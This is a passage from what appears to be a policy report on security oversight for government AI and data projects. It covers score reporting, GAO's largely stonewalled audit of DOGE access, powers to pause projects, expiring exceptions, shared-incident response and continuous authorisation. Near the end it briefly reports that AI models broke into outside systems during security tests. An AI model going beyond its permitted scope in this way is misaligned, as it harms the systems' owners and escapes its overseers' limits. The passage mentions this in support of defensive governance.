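| Median | 85% | 95% |
| Worst project | 85% | 35% |
| Gap between best and worst | 0 points | 60 points |

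Project 10 has lost most of its protection, but a minister who saw only the average would think security had improved. The median looks even better. If project 10 holds the same records as the other nine, an attacker now has an easy way to get them.

A quarterly report should give the worst score and the spread of scores at each security level. Mixing the levels would be misleading, because project C is supposed to have more protection than project A. The report should also include the longest-overdue repair, the number of environments that have sent no results for a week, and the weakest environment holding each shared dataset or model.

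A percentage score gives a missing signature the same weight as a missing second login factor, so a project could score 95% and lack the one control that would have stopped an intruder. Results should list by name any control in the common minimum that a project fails, whatever its score.

It is fairer to judge project leaders on how quickly they repair faults than on how many their teams find. Managers will be tempted to punish the project with the most faults, but that would encourage teams to stop looking. A project with no reported faults may simply not have been inspected.

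### When agencies refuse a check: GAO's audit of DOGE

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) began in January 2025 under a presidential order that required American agencies to give its central staff full and prompt access to their unclassified records and systems. Agencies also set up their own DOGE teams. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) describes an audit of how six agencies protected the systems their teams could access. The audit ran from March 2025 to September 2026.

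Four of the agencies reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems, which held contracts, grants, and staff and financial records. GAO was unable to establish whether team members could view personal information or change data. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (GAO and Bracken, 2026) describes what each agency supplied.

| Agency | What it supplied | Examples of what GAO didn't get |
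|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Access levels for eight systems; proof of a privacy briefing for six people and security training for four | Proof that the rest of the team had trained |
| Department of Education | Word that two of six team members had access; security rules signed by five | The level of access; the sixth person's signed rules |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Training records for two people; evidence of one background check under way and another from 2017 | Whether the 2017 check had a favourable result |
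| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial information on access | Anything on its controls |
| Small Business Administration and Department of Veterans Affairs | Nothing on access or controls | All of it |

Some agencies gave reasons for withholding records. NOAA's general counsel told GAO that it had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, the committee's senior minority-party member. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority, and an unsigned blog post, Bureaucracy Times' *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (2026), names the SEC as the other. The post adds that Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration never explained their silence. CFPB, the SEC and the Department of Education cited lawsuits or the nature of the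 information, and CFPB also complained of an undue burden on its work.

GAO replied that the law gives it ample authority, that it had obtained this kind of information from these agencies before, and that it keeps such material under the same confidentiality rules that bind the head of the agency. The worry about sensitive records was reasonable, but an agency can address it by letting auditors read the records on its premises. An agency that sincerely doubted GAO's authority could have asked another independent auditor to examine the same controls and published the result.

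The audit found no proof that anyone at the six agencies misused data, and it wasn't about AI projects. But if an agency can't or won't show who is allowed to change its records, model developers have little reason to trust those records as training data.

Two other audits show what GAO could learn when agencies gave it access. At the Treasury bureau that makes most federal payments, GAO found that the employee who sent the unencrypted payment data was on the DOGE team and had not obtained approval. It traced this to controls that the bureau had not fully put in place. The bureau had also mistakenly given the employee permission to change data in one payment system, MeriTalk reports, though GAO found no evidence of any changes. GAO made six recommendations, and the bureau had carried out none of them by September 2026.

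GAO found no evidence that, between 16 April and 25 July 2025, DOGE staff had entered the National Labor Relations Board systems it examined. This is reassuring only about that period. GAO notes that a member of the board's IT staff had alleged unlawful access by DOGE staff who arrived in March, and that the board's inspector general was investigating.

CFPB's disagreement with GAO has continued. Bracken (2026), in *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database*, reported on 4 December that the bureau had not answered further GAO questions, this time about its consumer complaint system. The bureau's general counsel called the matter a "non-existent issue".

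A ministry can avoid much of this by making inspection a condition of authorisation. If a project doesn't produce evidence for a control by an agreed date, the assessor records the control as failed. This gives the project's leader a reason to respond, and nobody has to argue about the auditor's powers while the access continues.

### Who may stop a project

An assessment can identify a serious risk without anyone acting on it. A report released by the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee cites an internal Social Security Administration assessment that put the likelihood of a data breach with catastrophic effects at 35 to 65 percent. The report urged DOGE to stop its high-risk projects, so the assessment had evidently not been enough to stop them. The range is wide and the report comes from one party, but even a 35 percent likelihood would justify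 asking who had the authority to stop the projects.

The ministry should give that power to several people, with different limits:

- Anyone on duty can disconnect an environment or pause an agent for up to a day without the project leader's consent.
- The data's owner can withdraw the data.
- The official who authorised the system can suspend it, or let it continue under conditions, such as a ban on new data until a repair is complete.

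Only the authorising official should be able to restart a suspended project, and only after someone from outside the project has retested the relevant control. Staff should isolate a suspect machine rather than wipe it, since its logs may show what the intruder did.

Pausing a development environment is usually easier than pausing a public service. If project B stops training for a week, claimants still get their money. Project A is harder to pause once rescue crews rely on its maps, so it needs a clean older model on a separate system, ready to use.

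### How exceptions end

An exception lets a project temporarily go without a required control, perhaps because its old software can't support a second login factor. The exception's expiry date has to be enforced. On Advana, the defence department's data platform, auditors found access forms that had expired years earlier.

The simplest method is to have the system enforce the exception's end date. On that date, it closes the account or connection unless someone has renewed the exception. The owner gets a warning a month before, which leaves time to fix the underlying problem. A first renewal could go to the official who approved the exception, and a second to someone more senior, with an explanation of why the problem hasn't been fixed. Without that second level of approval, a six-month exception can last for years through renewals that nobody reads.

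An exception should also end early if its reason disappears, so any event that triggers a new grade should also reopen the project's exceptions.

### When a shared asset may be compromised

Suppose the university finds signs of an intruder on the server that holds its copy of project B's records. The university can clean its own server, but the agency and the contractor may also be at risk. There is little published guidance on how organizations should respond together in this situation. A DoD memorandum on cloud security requires contracts to specify how a provider will report incidents and get an acknowledgement, but this covers one supplier and one customer, not a group of projects that hold the same data.

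The ministry needs one incident coordinator and an inventory that lists everyone who holds each asset. If the coordinator suspects an incident, they should warn everyone who holds the affected asset without waiting for proof. What the holders do next depends on the asset.

| What may be compromised | Other holders' first steps | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| A password or access key | Cancel it everywhere | Search the logs for its use since the earliest possible theft |
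| Training data or labels that someone may have altered | Stop training and compare hashes | Restore a clean copy and retrain from an earlier checkpoint |
| Stolen records | Check their own copies for signs of the same intruder | Warn the people in the records and delete copies nobody needs |
| Stolen model weights | Have staff check more claims by hand | Replace the live model with one that behaves differently |
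| A software library | Isolate machines that have it | Rebuild them and replace their keys |

Cancelling a key takes a few minutes, so staff should do it even if the alarm is probably false. Retraining a model may take weeks, so it makes sense to wait for evidence of tampering. The coordinator should keep links to the university closed until a tester from outside the university has checked the server, because if each project decided for itself, the one with the nearest deadline would probably reconnect first.

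### The objection that checking slows projects down

Carroll describes the American approval process as slow and duplicative. She argues that assessors rarely understand the software, its threats, the mission and the rules all at once, so the result is often "compliance theater". She quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because critical software fixes were waiting for approval. Delays in approving security fixes also leave systems vulnerable for longer.

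Teams shouldn't have to document settings that a machine already reports every day. The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid is moving from compliance-based security towards active defence, according to *CMS Pivots to Risk-Based Cybersecurity Model, CISO Says* (Bennet, 2026). But a check being a burden isn't enough reason to drop it. After the Pentagon halted outside certification of its contractors, a former defence chief information officer argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026) that the standard should not be loosened.

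Continuous authorisation is the main official attempt to get both speed and security. ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* (2025) quotes NIST's definition, under which an organisation maintains a system's authorisation by continuously monitoring its controls and risks. The defence version (DoD, 2022) has no expiry date and lasts as long as the system keeps its risk within the required limits. Teams can release software that meets those limits without seeking a new authorisation each time. If monitoring finds something outside the limits, the department's chief information security officer can revoke the continuous authorisation, and the system may return to its ordinary authorisation.

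The entry conditions are demanding. A system must already have an ordinary authorisation with no high-risk findings, and its owners must demonstrate a working dashboard and have specialists to defend the system. Well-run projects can meet these conditions and then move faster, while a small team without a security officer remains in the slower process. The reform could therefore widen the differences between projects. A shared platform can help avoid this, because DoD's criteria let one approval cover software that teams build and run inside it.

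There is little evidence on how well continuous authorisation works. Carroll concludes that approval was still a major obstacle in 2026, after more than a decade of reforms that included continuous authorisation. She found no baseline figures on approval times in public or internal government sources, so nobody can say how much time the reforms have saved. DoD wrote in July 2025 that it had not yet set criteria for AI systems. A ministry that tries the approach should record how long approvals and repairs take before it starts, then compare those times with the figures a year later.

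Carroll proposes requiring a short list of critical controls and replacing much of the remaining checklist with AI programs that attack the system continuously. She would still assess every system before approval, because a fine can't undo the loss of sensitive data. The AI programs could test a system far more often than human experts who visit once a year. But they would need strict limits, because models at two AI companies broke into outside systems during security tests in 2026. Project B could start by running one of these programs against a sealed copy of its environment that contains only records of invented claimants.
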